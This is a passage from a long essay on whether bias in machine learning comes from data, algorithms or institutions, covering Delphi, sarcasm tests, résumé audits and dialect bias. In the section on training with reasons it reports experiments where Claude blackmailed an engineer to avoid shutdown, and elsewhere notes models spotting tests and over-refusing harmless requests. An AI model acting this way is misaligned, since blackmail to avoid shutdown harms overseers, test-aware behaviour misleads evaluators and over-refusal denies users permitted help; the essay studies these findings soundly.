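Cowgill and colleagues found that flawed data caused most of the bias. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with less implicit bias on a psychological test wrote less biased programs. However, two men were more likely to make similar mistakes than a man and a woman, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair gave better results. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

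This is strong evidence for LeCun's side, because the researchers assigned the data at random. It is narrower than the title suggests, though. They could not assign gender or prejudice at random, and they compared engineers rather than learning methods. The test results were also objective. When the answers are human judgements, as in comment moderation, even a representative sample can contain the moderators' prejudices.

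A third of the benefit of representative data came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to financial incentives when they had better data. This also makes it harder to separate the two causes, since one could credit that third to the data, which caused the extra effort, or to the engineers, whose effort made the data more useful.

### When shares of blame have no definite size

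A bias often cannot be divided into a percentage that comes from the data and a percentage that comes from the algorithm. Suppose a newspaper can choose between two algorithms. The table shows the gap between two groups, in percentage points, that each algorithm produces.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Fair data | 0 | 0 |
| Biased data | 10 | 20 |

The newspaper uses algorithm B with biased data, so its gap is 20 points. One way to divide this gap between the data and the algorithm is to start from fair data and algorithm A, which produce no gap, and change one thing at a time. If the data change first, the gap rises from 0 to 10 and switching to algorithm B adds the other 10, so the algorithm's share is 10 points. If the algorithm changes first, the gap stays at 0 and the biased data then add all 20, so the algorithm's share is zero, even though the newspaper ends up with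 the same system.

More precise measurements would not help, because the table already contains all the facts. Averaging over both orders gives 5 points to the algorithm and 15 to the data. This average is called the Shapley value, and economists use it to divide the proceeds of cooperation. The rule is consistent, but it is still a convention for splitting something the two factors produced together.

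In the face experiment by Laszkiewicz and colleagues, nearly all the reduction in unevenness comes from whichever is changed first, the data or the algorithm. DDRM had an unevenness score of 0.70 with skewed data. Balancing the data lowered the score to 0.05, and so did replacing DDRM with posterior sampling while keeping the skewed data. Making both changes lowered it to 0.04. LeCun and his critics could therefore both cite this experiment without misstating the numbers.

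The bias here can't be divided into a share from the data and a share from the algorithm, because one factor multiplies the effect of the other. In the earlier equation, *k* is 1 for algorithm A and 2 for algorithm B, and each algorithm multiplies the gap in the data by its *k*. If algorithm B instead added a fixed 6 points whatever the data, its share would be 6 points in either order. A bias that a method adds regardless of the data, as the misreading claim describes, therefore has a definite size. Much of the evidence that algorithms matter, including the tuning formula that Xiao and colleagues analysed, concerns amplification, which has no definite size.

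A newspaper can still ask how a particular change to its present system would affect the gap. Correcting the data would reduce the gap from 20 points to 0, and switching to algorithm A would reduce it to 10. These reductions add up to 30 points, more than the whole gap, so they cannot be shares of it. But the newspaper can choose between the changes if it knows these reductions and how much money and time each change would take. Correcting the data would be the better choice if the newspaper could afford it, while switching algorithms might take an afternoon.

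### The institution around the model

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness is a property of an institution's whole decision-making process, including the officials who use the model, the people it affects and the possibility of appeal. Both sides of this debate look for the bias inside the system, which on this view is often the wrong place. Narayanan's argument is close to Feenberg's view that bias can come from how neutral parts fit together in a particular society.

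Narayanan's clearest evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges began to use a program that estimated the risk of releasing defendants before trial. White defendants benefited more than Black ones because judges in rural, mostly white counties became more lenient while judges in racially mixed urban areas changed less, not because the program was more biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, releases increased by similar amounts for both groups.

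Suppose a rural county has 900 white defendants and 100 Black ones, and an urban county has 500 of each. The release rate rises by 10 percentage points in the rural county and by 2 in the urban one, for both races. Overall, 100 more of the 1,400 white defendants go free, an increase of 7.1 points, but only 20 more of the 600 Black defendants do, an increase of 3.3 points. The gap arises because the release rate rises more in the county where most defendants are white, and someone who examined only the program's data and formula would not find that.

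Comparing groups can also miss harms that everyone shares. Narayanan describes a hiring tool that gave the same video interview a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Such a tool's decisions might be arbitrary even if it treated men and women equally. Employers mostly use automated screening for low-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres. An audit that compares the applicants for one job cannot detect that richer applicants for other jobs never face the tool.

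Drawing on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, Narayanan also argues that officials usually discover what they value by choosing between particular policies, and can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Machine learning, however, requires an objective in advance. If nobody with the proper authority supplies one, the engineers may choose whatever is technically convenient. In Weber's terms, somebody has to settle a substantive question before the formal procedure can start, and the choice may then look like a technical detail.

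This does not establish that institutions always matter more than data or algorithms. Narayanan accepts that changing or withdrawing an algorithm was reasonable in some cases, including that of a résumé screener Amazon abandoned because of gender bias. The Kentucky study shows that an institution can account for a disparity, but not how often this happens. Adding the institution as a third factor makes it even harder to divide the blame, because three factors can be changed in six different orders, compared with two orders for two factors.

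An institution's rules can determine whether anyone's understanding makes a difference. Narayanan retells the experience of Viana Ferguson, a former content moderator at Facebook, who came across a picture of a white family with a Black child, captioned "a home is ...". There was no animal in the picture, and Ferguson saw at once that the post was racist. Ferguson's manager would not remove it, apparently because the rules did not cover an insult that arose only from the picture and caption together. A model that understood the post as well as Ferguson did would have made no more difference under the same rules.

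## Whether trained models can interpret values and context

Viana Ferguson understood the post but had no authority to remove it. The misreading claim concerns the opposite case, in which a system makes decisions about things it doesn't understand. The claim holds only if nothing built by calculation can grasp values or context.

### Reckoning and judgement

One defence of this premise comes from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who in a 2019 book contrasted judgement with "reckoning", his term for what present-day computers do. *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, by Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, takes up the distinction and describes reckoning as processing data by calculation and formal rationality. Reckoning treats data as facts, and it can include values only if someone has fixed them beforehand. Judgement means deciding in the light of the social and historical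 context and of the different ways things might turn out. It requires imagination and empathy, and it includes working out which values are relevant. For example, the newspaper's filter is reckoning when it scores the reader's comment at 0.91, but a moderator needs judgement to decide whether the rule against insults was meant for people who report them.

The paper's own example is the Covid-19 pandemic. In some countries, officials kept questioning the data behind the forecasts and weighed the social and economic costs of each measure. In others, officials simply followed figures such as the infection rate and hospital capacity. All of these officials were human, so the example shows that people can reckon but leaves open whether machines can judge.

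Moser and colleagues argue that reckoning assumes a world of separate things with fully defined relationships, whereas judgement assumes that nobody can ever understand the world completely. This account of reckoning fits a program with hand-written rules well. It fits a language model less well, because nobody gave the model a definition of an insult, and its predictions depend on all the words around the one it is predicting. Moser and colleagues also call reckoning "insensitive to context", yet a model that predicts "he" after a sentence about a nurse scratching his beard is at least modestly sensitive to context. Responding to words may still be different from understanding the situation they describe, but the difference matters to the misreading claim only if it leads to errors.

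### Do organisations judge any better?

Jemielniak's 2026 article names four mechanisms by which optimisation makes an organisation's decisions less rational. The first is proxy optimisation, in which a measurable target replaces the real goal. For example, an American healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. Past spending on Black patients was lower than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, and optimising it better only reproduced the inequity more efficiently. The second is automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when they have evidence against it. The third is decontextualisation, as when welfare software had no category for a homeless applicant. The fourth is that precise answers discourage people from asking whether they are pursuing the right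 target.

Of Jemielniak's points, only decontextualisation concerns what a system can interpret. People chose cost as the proxy, and automation bias and the loss of questioning are effects on the staff. Most of the argument would still hold if a model understood every case perfectly, so it is a good reason for caution but gives little support to the premise.

In a reply, *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska objects that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised organisation, when real ones also ignore warnings and seldom question their own goals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how NASA's routines kept people from recognising that something was going wrong before the space shuttle Challenger was lost. Przegalinska reads the healthcare case as a reason to choose better proxies and audit them for bias. Jemielniak lists the capacities that make up "genuine"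 rationality, such as sensitivity to context, without explaining why an algorithm could not approximate them.

Przegalinska concedes that current narrow systems cannot question how a problem is framed, but adds that many human decision-makers can't either. Whether people and AI together question their premises better than people alone is an empirical question, and Przegalinska calls the evidence mixed.

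### What a training procedure settles

The main objection to the premise is that a formal training procedure does not determine what the trained system can do. Suppose the newspaper hires the ten applicants with the highest marks in a written test. This rule is entirely formal, but the moderators it selects may be able to do more than follow rules. If the test includes difficult comments, the rule will tend to select perceptive readers. Training also uses a number to select a model's parameter settings, and we can't tell from this alone whether the model can distinguish an insult from a report of one.

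The analogy is limited because applicants already have their abilities, whereas a model has to gain its abilities through training. A rule also selects only for what it measures, so an applicant might pass by learning the quirks of the test. Models do something similar when they rely on an easy clue, such as the inverted colours in Hall and colleagues' experiments. The objection therefore shows only that the premise doesn't follow from how models are made. Finding out whether the premise is true requires testing the models.

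Such tests have to treat people and models alike. An earlier study found that people did fairly well on a set of deliberately tricky comprehension questions, but *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* found that they did so only when they could reread the statements. When rereading was harder, people's accuracy fell below that of several language models, and two newer models, o1-mini and GPT-5, made no mistakes. However, these puzzles have agreed answers and involve hardly any values.

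### A model trained on moral judgements

Delphi is a more direct test, because its developers trained it to predict what people would say about the morality of everyday conduct. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They followed the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect people's judgements of many cases and look for the patterns behind them. They combined four existing datasets into 1.7 million judgements, mostly by educated, white American crowdworkers, and used them to train a version of T5-11B that had already learned to answer common-sense questions.

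Delphi's answers matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time on situations that were not in its training data, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from exposure to the kind of answer the researchers wanted.

Delphi also responded to context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations that added details to simpler ones. Each time, the added detail moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the change matched too. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the premise, because Delphi was trained only to predict labels, yet it learned to track distinctions that people draw for moral reasons.

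It still made mistakes that people rarely make, especially on outlandish questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. It also labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to form statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement by Delphi as bias and found it for 1.3% of the 8,094 statements. The rate was 6.1% for descriptions of economic position, such as "homeless people", and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have meant that people lack these rights in practice, not that they shouldn't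 have them. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreements to biases in the data, which supports the inheritance claim more than the misreading claim.

They tried two remedies. The first added human judgements on about 78,000 questions from users of a public demonstration, many of them about race or gender, and reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%. The second combined Delphi's answers with explicit moral rules such as "do not kill". It did 3.7 percentage points better on morally extreme questions designed to trip Delphi up, but 2 points worse on ordinary ones. Formal rules thus corrected some errors in a model that had learned from examples, the opposite of what one would expect if formality were the problem.

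Jiang and colleagues conclude that learning from people's judgements is promising but needs principles to limit the prejudices a model picks up. They say Delphi is not ready to be an authority on anyone's daily decisions. Its 92.8% score measures agreement with a particular group of Americans, so an answer that repeats their mistakes counts as correct.

### Sarcasm and implied meaning

The words of a sarcastic message often don't reveal the sarcasm. In an experiment reported in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, people saw sarcasm in 82% of cases when given background information that suggested it, and in only 2% when the background suggested sincerity. A filter that receives only the message lacks the background information people use to interpret it.

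Older language models were poor at detecting sarcasm. According to *Enhancing sarcasm detection on social media*, GPT-3 and Claude 2 scored between 0.50 and 0.60 out of 1 when researchers gave them only the text. *CFMS* (2026) tested later models on posts that combine words and pictures. GPT-4o classified about 77% of the Chinese posts and 79% of the English ones correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 77% and 72%. The two studies used different material, so the figures only roughly indicate progress. Recognising metaphors was harder, and GPT-4o scored only 41.5% in Chinese.

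The prompt also affects how well a model interprets implied meaning. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) added an account of Grice's theory of conversation to the prompts of small models. One model's score on irony rose from 0.47 to 0.70, though its score on deceit fell from 0.77 to 0.66. Nobody had retrained the model, so it must already have had some ability that the plain prompt did not bring out.

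Some groups may suffer more from misreading than others. *The Register Gap* (2026) notes that Nigerians can signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin, which tests built from English alone don't capture. A model could do well on those tests and still take Nigerian sarcasm literally. The misreading claim needs to explain why decisions would be unfair and not just poor. Errors like this would explain it, but somebody would have to measure how often they happen.

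Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, came close to the paired test needed to check the misreading claim. They kept a question the same and changed the situation around it. For example, a timid guest who asks a host sitting in a draught "Don't you feel cold?" might be asking the host to close a window. Twelve models chose the implied meaning from five options, most of which would have been right in some other situation. On 67% of 400 difficult items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the answer that most people had chosen. The people themselves averaged 88%.

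The gap probably overstates the models' weakness. Arai and Ren selected the 400 items partly because models and people disagreed about them. They also required at least four of five people to agree on each item, so if the 88% comes from the same people, it could not have been below 80%. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%. More detailed instructions raised the score of one of the smallest models, GPT-5-nano, from 41% to 73% but hardly helped the larger ones.

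Arai and Ren found that the models tended to err by reading hostility into situations where people gave the speaker the benefit of the doubt. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but models tended to choose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A comment filter with the same tendency would hide harmless comments more often than it let abusive ones through, which is a statistical bias. Whether that bias is also unfair depends on whose comments the filter classifies as hostile.

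### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

A good interpreter should change its verdict when a relevant fact changes, but not when only the wording does. Delphi did fairly well at responding to changed facts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether verdicts hold when the wording changes. They collected 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each story in several ways, and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

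| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (inconsistency over three identical runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions in the prompt | 22.5% |
| The task, with no request for a verdict | 55.0% |

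Trivial edits to the stories changed the verdicts no more often than repeating the question did. Retelling the same quarrel from another point of view changed almost a quarter of the verdicts, although two reviewers who checked 100 of the altered stories agreed that the conflict was the same in all of them. Asking for the explanation before the verdict had about as large an effect. When the story changed, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed in 54% of cases, compared with 9% for verdicts that the other person was at fault.

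The 55% figure is less reliable. When models received a story without instructions, they gave free-form advice, which another model then classified. Two people who classified a sample of this advice agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, but they agreed 89% of the time on whether the advice blamed the narrator. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when asked for a verdict and in 9% when given only the story. Someone who tells a chatbot their story without asking for a verdict may therefore get a kinder response than someone who asks for one.

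In one story, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. The models may have failed to separate what happened from how he described it, but a human reader might also have found the new ending defensive. The results show that a single test can't establish what a model "thinks" about a quarrel. They don't show that people would be steadier, because the study compared models with one another and with themselves. The models' judgements could also be unfair if they depend on how skilfully someone tells the story.

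A model can also choose the same side as most people and still misrepresent how sure they are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. Larger models mostly favored the same side as the majority, but their answers were nearly uniform, while people's were more divided. The models seem to have amplified the majority's preferences rather than misread them.

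### Training with reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to teach judgement more explicitly. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and conduct it wants from Claude. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the earlier constitution had concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails instead of judgement in particular situations. The new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It runs to about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

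In Weber's terms, this approach gives up some calculability. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which describes a way to train models to act on their stated principles, notes that different judges may reach different verdicts under a vague rule about being "good and respectful" but should reach similar ones under precise rules. Reasons may help a model handle cases that no rule covers, but they make its behavior harder to predict.

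The best evidence that reasons make a difference comes from Anthropic's own experiments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

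Another dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked even though it looked quite different from the test. It matched the earlier improvement with about 1/28 as much text. The most important step in making it was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

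One plausible explanation is that examples without reasons fit too many rules. Ten thousand refusals to cheat fit both "do not cheat" and "do not cheat in stories like these". Adding the reasons for refusing gives the model more text to predict, and that text fits the first rule better than the second. If so, the model learns from reasons through the same numerical objective as from any other text, and its reliance on calculation does not prevent this.

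*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) reports a similar effect with small add-ons to a model. Training the add-ons on texts based on a constitution, without any harmful requests, made the model better at resisting jailbreaks. Increasing an add-on's strength improved the defence further but made the model less willing to help with harmless requests. A model that refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is misreading it, so more training on values does not guarantee better interpretation.

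There are other reasons for caution. In Anthropic's examples, the answers that came with explanations may also have been better in other ways, and refraining from blackmail is a different skill from understanding a stranger's comment. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations they didn't test and don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Anthropic (2026) looked for misconduct in simulations from summer 2026 and still found it in leading models, including its own.

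Pourdavood, in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that a model trained on a written constitution may also reflect the culture of the people who wrote it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) partly addresses this by training a model to reason about whatever principles it receives, so that users can supply their own. The newspaper could give such a model its comment policy, but if the policy were designed to silence a minority, a model that interpreted it well would silence that minority more effectively.

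### Interpreting a value and applying it

Whether a model interprets a value correctly is therefore a separate question from whether the model should apply it. A judge whose brother is on trial must step aside, even if she understands the case better than anyone else. Conversely, a school may fill its last places by lottery, which involves no interpretation, because parents would rather trust chance than anyone's judgement.

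Better scores on sarcasm tests are relevant only to the first question. The second depends partly on who answers for mistakes. Jemielniak cites research on cases where staff are blamed for an automated system's failures because they had the authority to overrule it, even though they lacked the time or information to do so. People may also find a score harder to dispute than an argument, since a score looks like a measurement. Przegalinska cites the opposite view, that formal systems are easier to challenge because outsiders can examine their logic, but this is more convincing for a published rule than for a model with billions of parameters.

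Moser and colleagues add that decisions shape morality as well as express it. When moderators argue over a new kind of comment, they may change the newspaper's idea of what counts as abuse. If a model settled every such case correctly by last year's standards, moderators would have fewer opportunities to change those standards.

Some developers also separate the two questions. Jiang and colleagues leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor to Delphi should give people ethical advice. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical views for now, because training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A newspaper could follow the same principle by having a model explain how it interprets a comment and letting a moderator decide whether to hide it. This would help only if the moderator read the comment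 before the explanation, because of automation bias.

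## How regular the bias is in the outputs of current models

A newspaper that leaves the final decision to a moderator still needs to know how often its model leans against some group of readers, and which group that is. When critics say that machine learning reliably produces biased outputs, they could mean any of four things:

- every model shows some bias in some test
- the bias points the same way as the bias in the data
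- the bias is about as large in one model as in another
- the bias survives post-training

A model could fit only one of these descriptions. Much of the best evidence comes from hiring, where economists had already tested human employers for bias and researchers could give language models the same test.

### Résumé audits that disagree

In a résumé audit, the applications are identical except for the name at the top, such as Latisha Williams on one and Katie Williams on the other. The hiring experiment from which Caliskan and colleagues took some of the names for their study worked the same way.

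Four audits of language models came to different conclusions about who benefits. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used embedding models, which turn a whole document into a vector, and selected the 10% of résumés whose vectors were closest to that of a job description. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score randomly assembled résumés for entry-level jobs. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, covers more models.

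Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave chatbots a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took tests that models passed and made them more realistic by naming the employer and describing its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

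| Audit | Models | Material | Who did better | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | 554 résumés, 120 names | White people; men | White names ahead in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6%; men ahead in 51.9%, women in 11.1% |
| An and colleagues | 5 chatbots (figures are for GPT-3.5) | About 361,000 résumés | Women; white men over Black men | Compared with white men, on a 100-point scale: Black women +0.38, white women +0.22, Black men −0.30 |
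| Rozado | 22 chatbots | 700 CVs, about 30,700 choices | Women | Chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and 4 open models | 111 real résumés, plus written scenarios | Black people; women | Interview rates up to 12 points higher |

These figures are on different scales. The 85.1%, for example, is the share of tests in which white names did significantly better, not how much better they did.

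The bias also depends heavily on which names are tested. In their main test, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the names of Black men, to match the two groups' shares of the American population. When they used white names that were no more common than the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have responded largely to how common a name was. An employer using these models could still reject more Black applicants if their names are rarer on average, but hostile writing about Black people need not be the cause.

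GPT-3.5's penalty for Black men averaged only 0.3 points, but because the model mostly gave multiples of 5, this could mean that 6 in every 100 Black men lost a full 5 points. An and colleagues estimate that if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of similar white men. White women's would be 1.4 points higher and Black women's 1.7 points higher. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

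The models Rozado tested gave men and women nearly the same scores when they rated one CV at a time, with an average difference of 0.09 standard deviations. The preference appeared when they had to choose between two similar CVs. Similarly, forcing an answer about the kitchen photographs turned a modest majority into a near-total one.

Other audits add to the disagreement. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) reports on research with Indian job advertisements, in which most of the models recommended equally qualified women for lower-paid jobs. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified applicant lower when given any name, male or female, than when given no name, while another scored a well-qualified applicant higher when given any name. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé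 audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

### Newer models and stricter tests

Some of the disagreement might come from testing models of different ages. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, therefore gave the same test to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job postings and answered "yes" or "no" to each candidate.

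GPT-3.5, the oldest model, output "yes" for only the white candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white people. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black people, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant preference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women.

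The apparent change between generations rests on one older model, GPT-3.5. Even the direction of that model's bias depends on the test, because An and colleagues found that it scored women higher than men. The results also suggest that the size of the bias varies between models. Meta released two Llama models within four months of each other in 2024. The smaller one favoured Black candidates by 3.01 points and the larger one by a statistically insignificant 0.16.

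Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined how models are tested for bias. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a total of 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications in each field carried 40 different names, and the models had to rate, accept or reject, or rank them. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons.

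Such a correction matters because 36 tests of perfectly fair models would produce about 1.8 false alarms at the usual 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%. With enough tests, every model will almost certainly show bias in at least one, so an employer learns very little from "reliably" in this sense.

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the models are fair, though. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by planting artificial gaps in some rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Their evidence is strongest for hiring, where the rate of "yes" answers differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point. Their rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research.

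They also used short, plain prompts, which may hide bias. When Karvonen and Marks gave open models anti-bias instructions, the gaps were less than 2 points on simple prompts. Adding details about Meta as the employer widened the gap for one of those models, Mistral Small, from 2 points to 11. The 2026 models might likewise favour some group if the prompt resembled a real company's.

Models may also respond differently because a request looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under names that signalled different races, the models always declared a tie. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, they usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. But they also declared a tie every time the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and gave the same explanation about 89% of the time. Identical applications always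 looked like a test, so the researchers could not tell whether the models declared ties because the applications were identical or because the request looked like a test.

They had more success with groups of applications of varying quality, where only 2% of the models' unprompted explanations mentioned bias. When the researchers offered a list of possible explanations, the models picked bias for 70% of these groups. But they also picked it for 74% of similar groups that contained no racial contrast, so the list had evidently prompted the answer.

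The order of the candidates had at least as clear an effect as their names. Vohra and Ravikiran's models moved the first candidate up by 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same rankings, although the difference was within the margin of error. Rozado's models chose the first of two candidates 63.5% of the time. This effect would only add noise if an employer listed candidates in random order, but an employer who listed them alphabetically would put applicants with surnames like Zhang at a disadvantage, as the Toronto school boards did.

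Researchers can also create an apparent bias by accident. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's additional tests, with reworded instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white names on a five-point scale. But the Black and white names had appeared on different applications, and the gap fell to 0.01 when they compared scores for the same applications.

It is also not always clear what counts as bias in a test. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job-seekers of different races and rate their interest in an advertisement. When the wording subtly suggested that some people were unwelcome, Black characters reported the least interest, about 6.8 out of 10 for both women and men. That might be a stereotype, or it might be a fair guess at how a Black reader would feel about such an advertisement, which is the kind of interpretation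 that Nishant and colleagues think calculation cannot supply.

### What the reversals mean for the inheritance claim

The bias in recent chatbots' outputs doesn't reliably point in the same direction as the bias in their pretraining data. Caliskan and colleagues showed that the text language models learn from links white names with pleasant words and men with careers. A model that only passed on these associations should favour white people and men, but most of the recent chatbots in these audits show no preference or lean the other way.

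The bias could still be inherited from a different source, because post-training examples and ratings are also human judgements, and the people who supplied them may have preferred answers that favoured women and minorities. VoxDev suggests that developers may have overcompensated when they tried to remove some biases. Gao and colleagues similarly think that post-training first reversed the bias from pretraining and then, as methods improved, brought it closer to zero. Neither group tested its explanation by retraining a model with different ratings, and Rozado considers the cause an open question.

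Instructions in the prompt probably don't fully explain the preference for Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks told their models not to discriminate, which might have made them overcompensate, but the models Gao and colleagues audited leaned the same way without any such instruction. Karvonen and Marks also removed every phrase about diversity from Meta's description of its culture, and the preference remained about as strong.

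A model can reverse the traditional preference for men and still keep the inherited stereotype about which jobs suit women. Rozado's models favoured women on average in all 70 professions, but the preference tended to be stronger in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. Suppose a model favours women by 12 points for nursing jobs and by 2 points for carpentry. It favours women overall, but the 10-point difference between the two jobs follows the traditional pattern. In the earlier equation, *a* has moved in women's favour while *k* is still positive. Gadhia and colleagues found the same combination in stories about people at work.

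Résumé audits provide little evidence about the misreading claim, because two identical résumés give a model the same context to interpret. The preference for the first candidate is harder to trace to anyone's prejudice, but a model could have learned it from text too, since people often put their best option first when they write a list. The preference is therefore not clear evidence that calculation creates bias.

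Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as unfair because they think a screener should treat equally qualified people equally. In Weber's terms, this is a formal standard. Someone who wants hiring to make up for earlier exclusion could apply a substantive standard instead and object less to a small preference for Black applicants. The audits can measure a gap, but they can't determine which standard an employer should use.

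### Bias that direct questions miss

A name is an obvious signal of race, and developers know that people test models with names. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used dialect, a less obvious signal. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like without mentioning race. In one pair, the African American English version begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the standard version begins "I am so happy".

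For each tweet, the researchers measured the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" after the words "a person who says this tends to be". If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, the model would associate the dialect with laziness. GPT-2 and two other models linked the dialect most strongly with adjectives including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In a psychological study from the 1930s, white Americans had often picked the same three words to describe Black people.

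Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to decide hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. In a scenario where the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard speakers. They also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. Nothing in the tweets could justify the differences in the trials, although no court would decide a case this way and a model with real evidence might give the dialect less weight.

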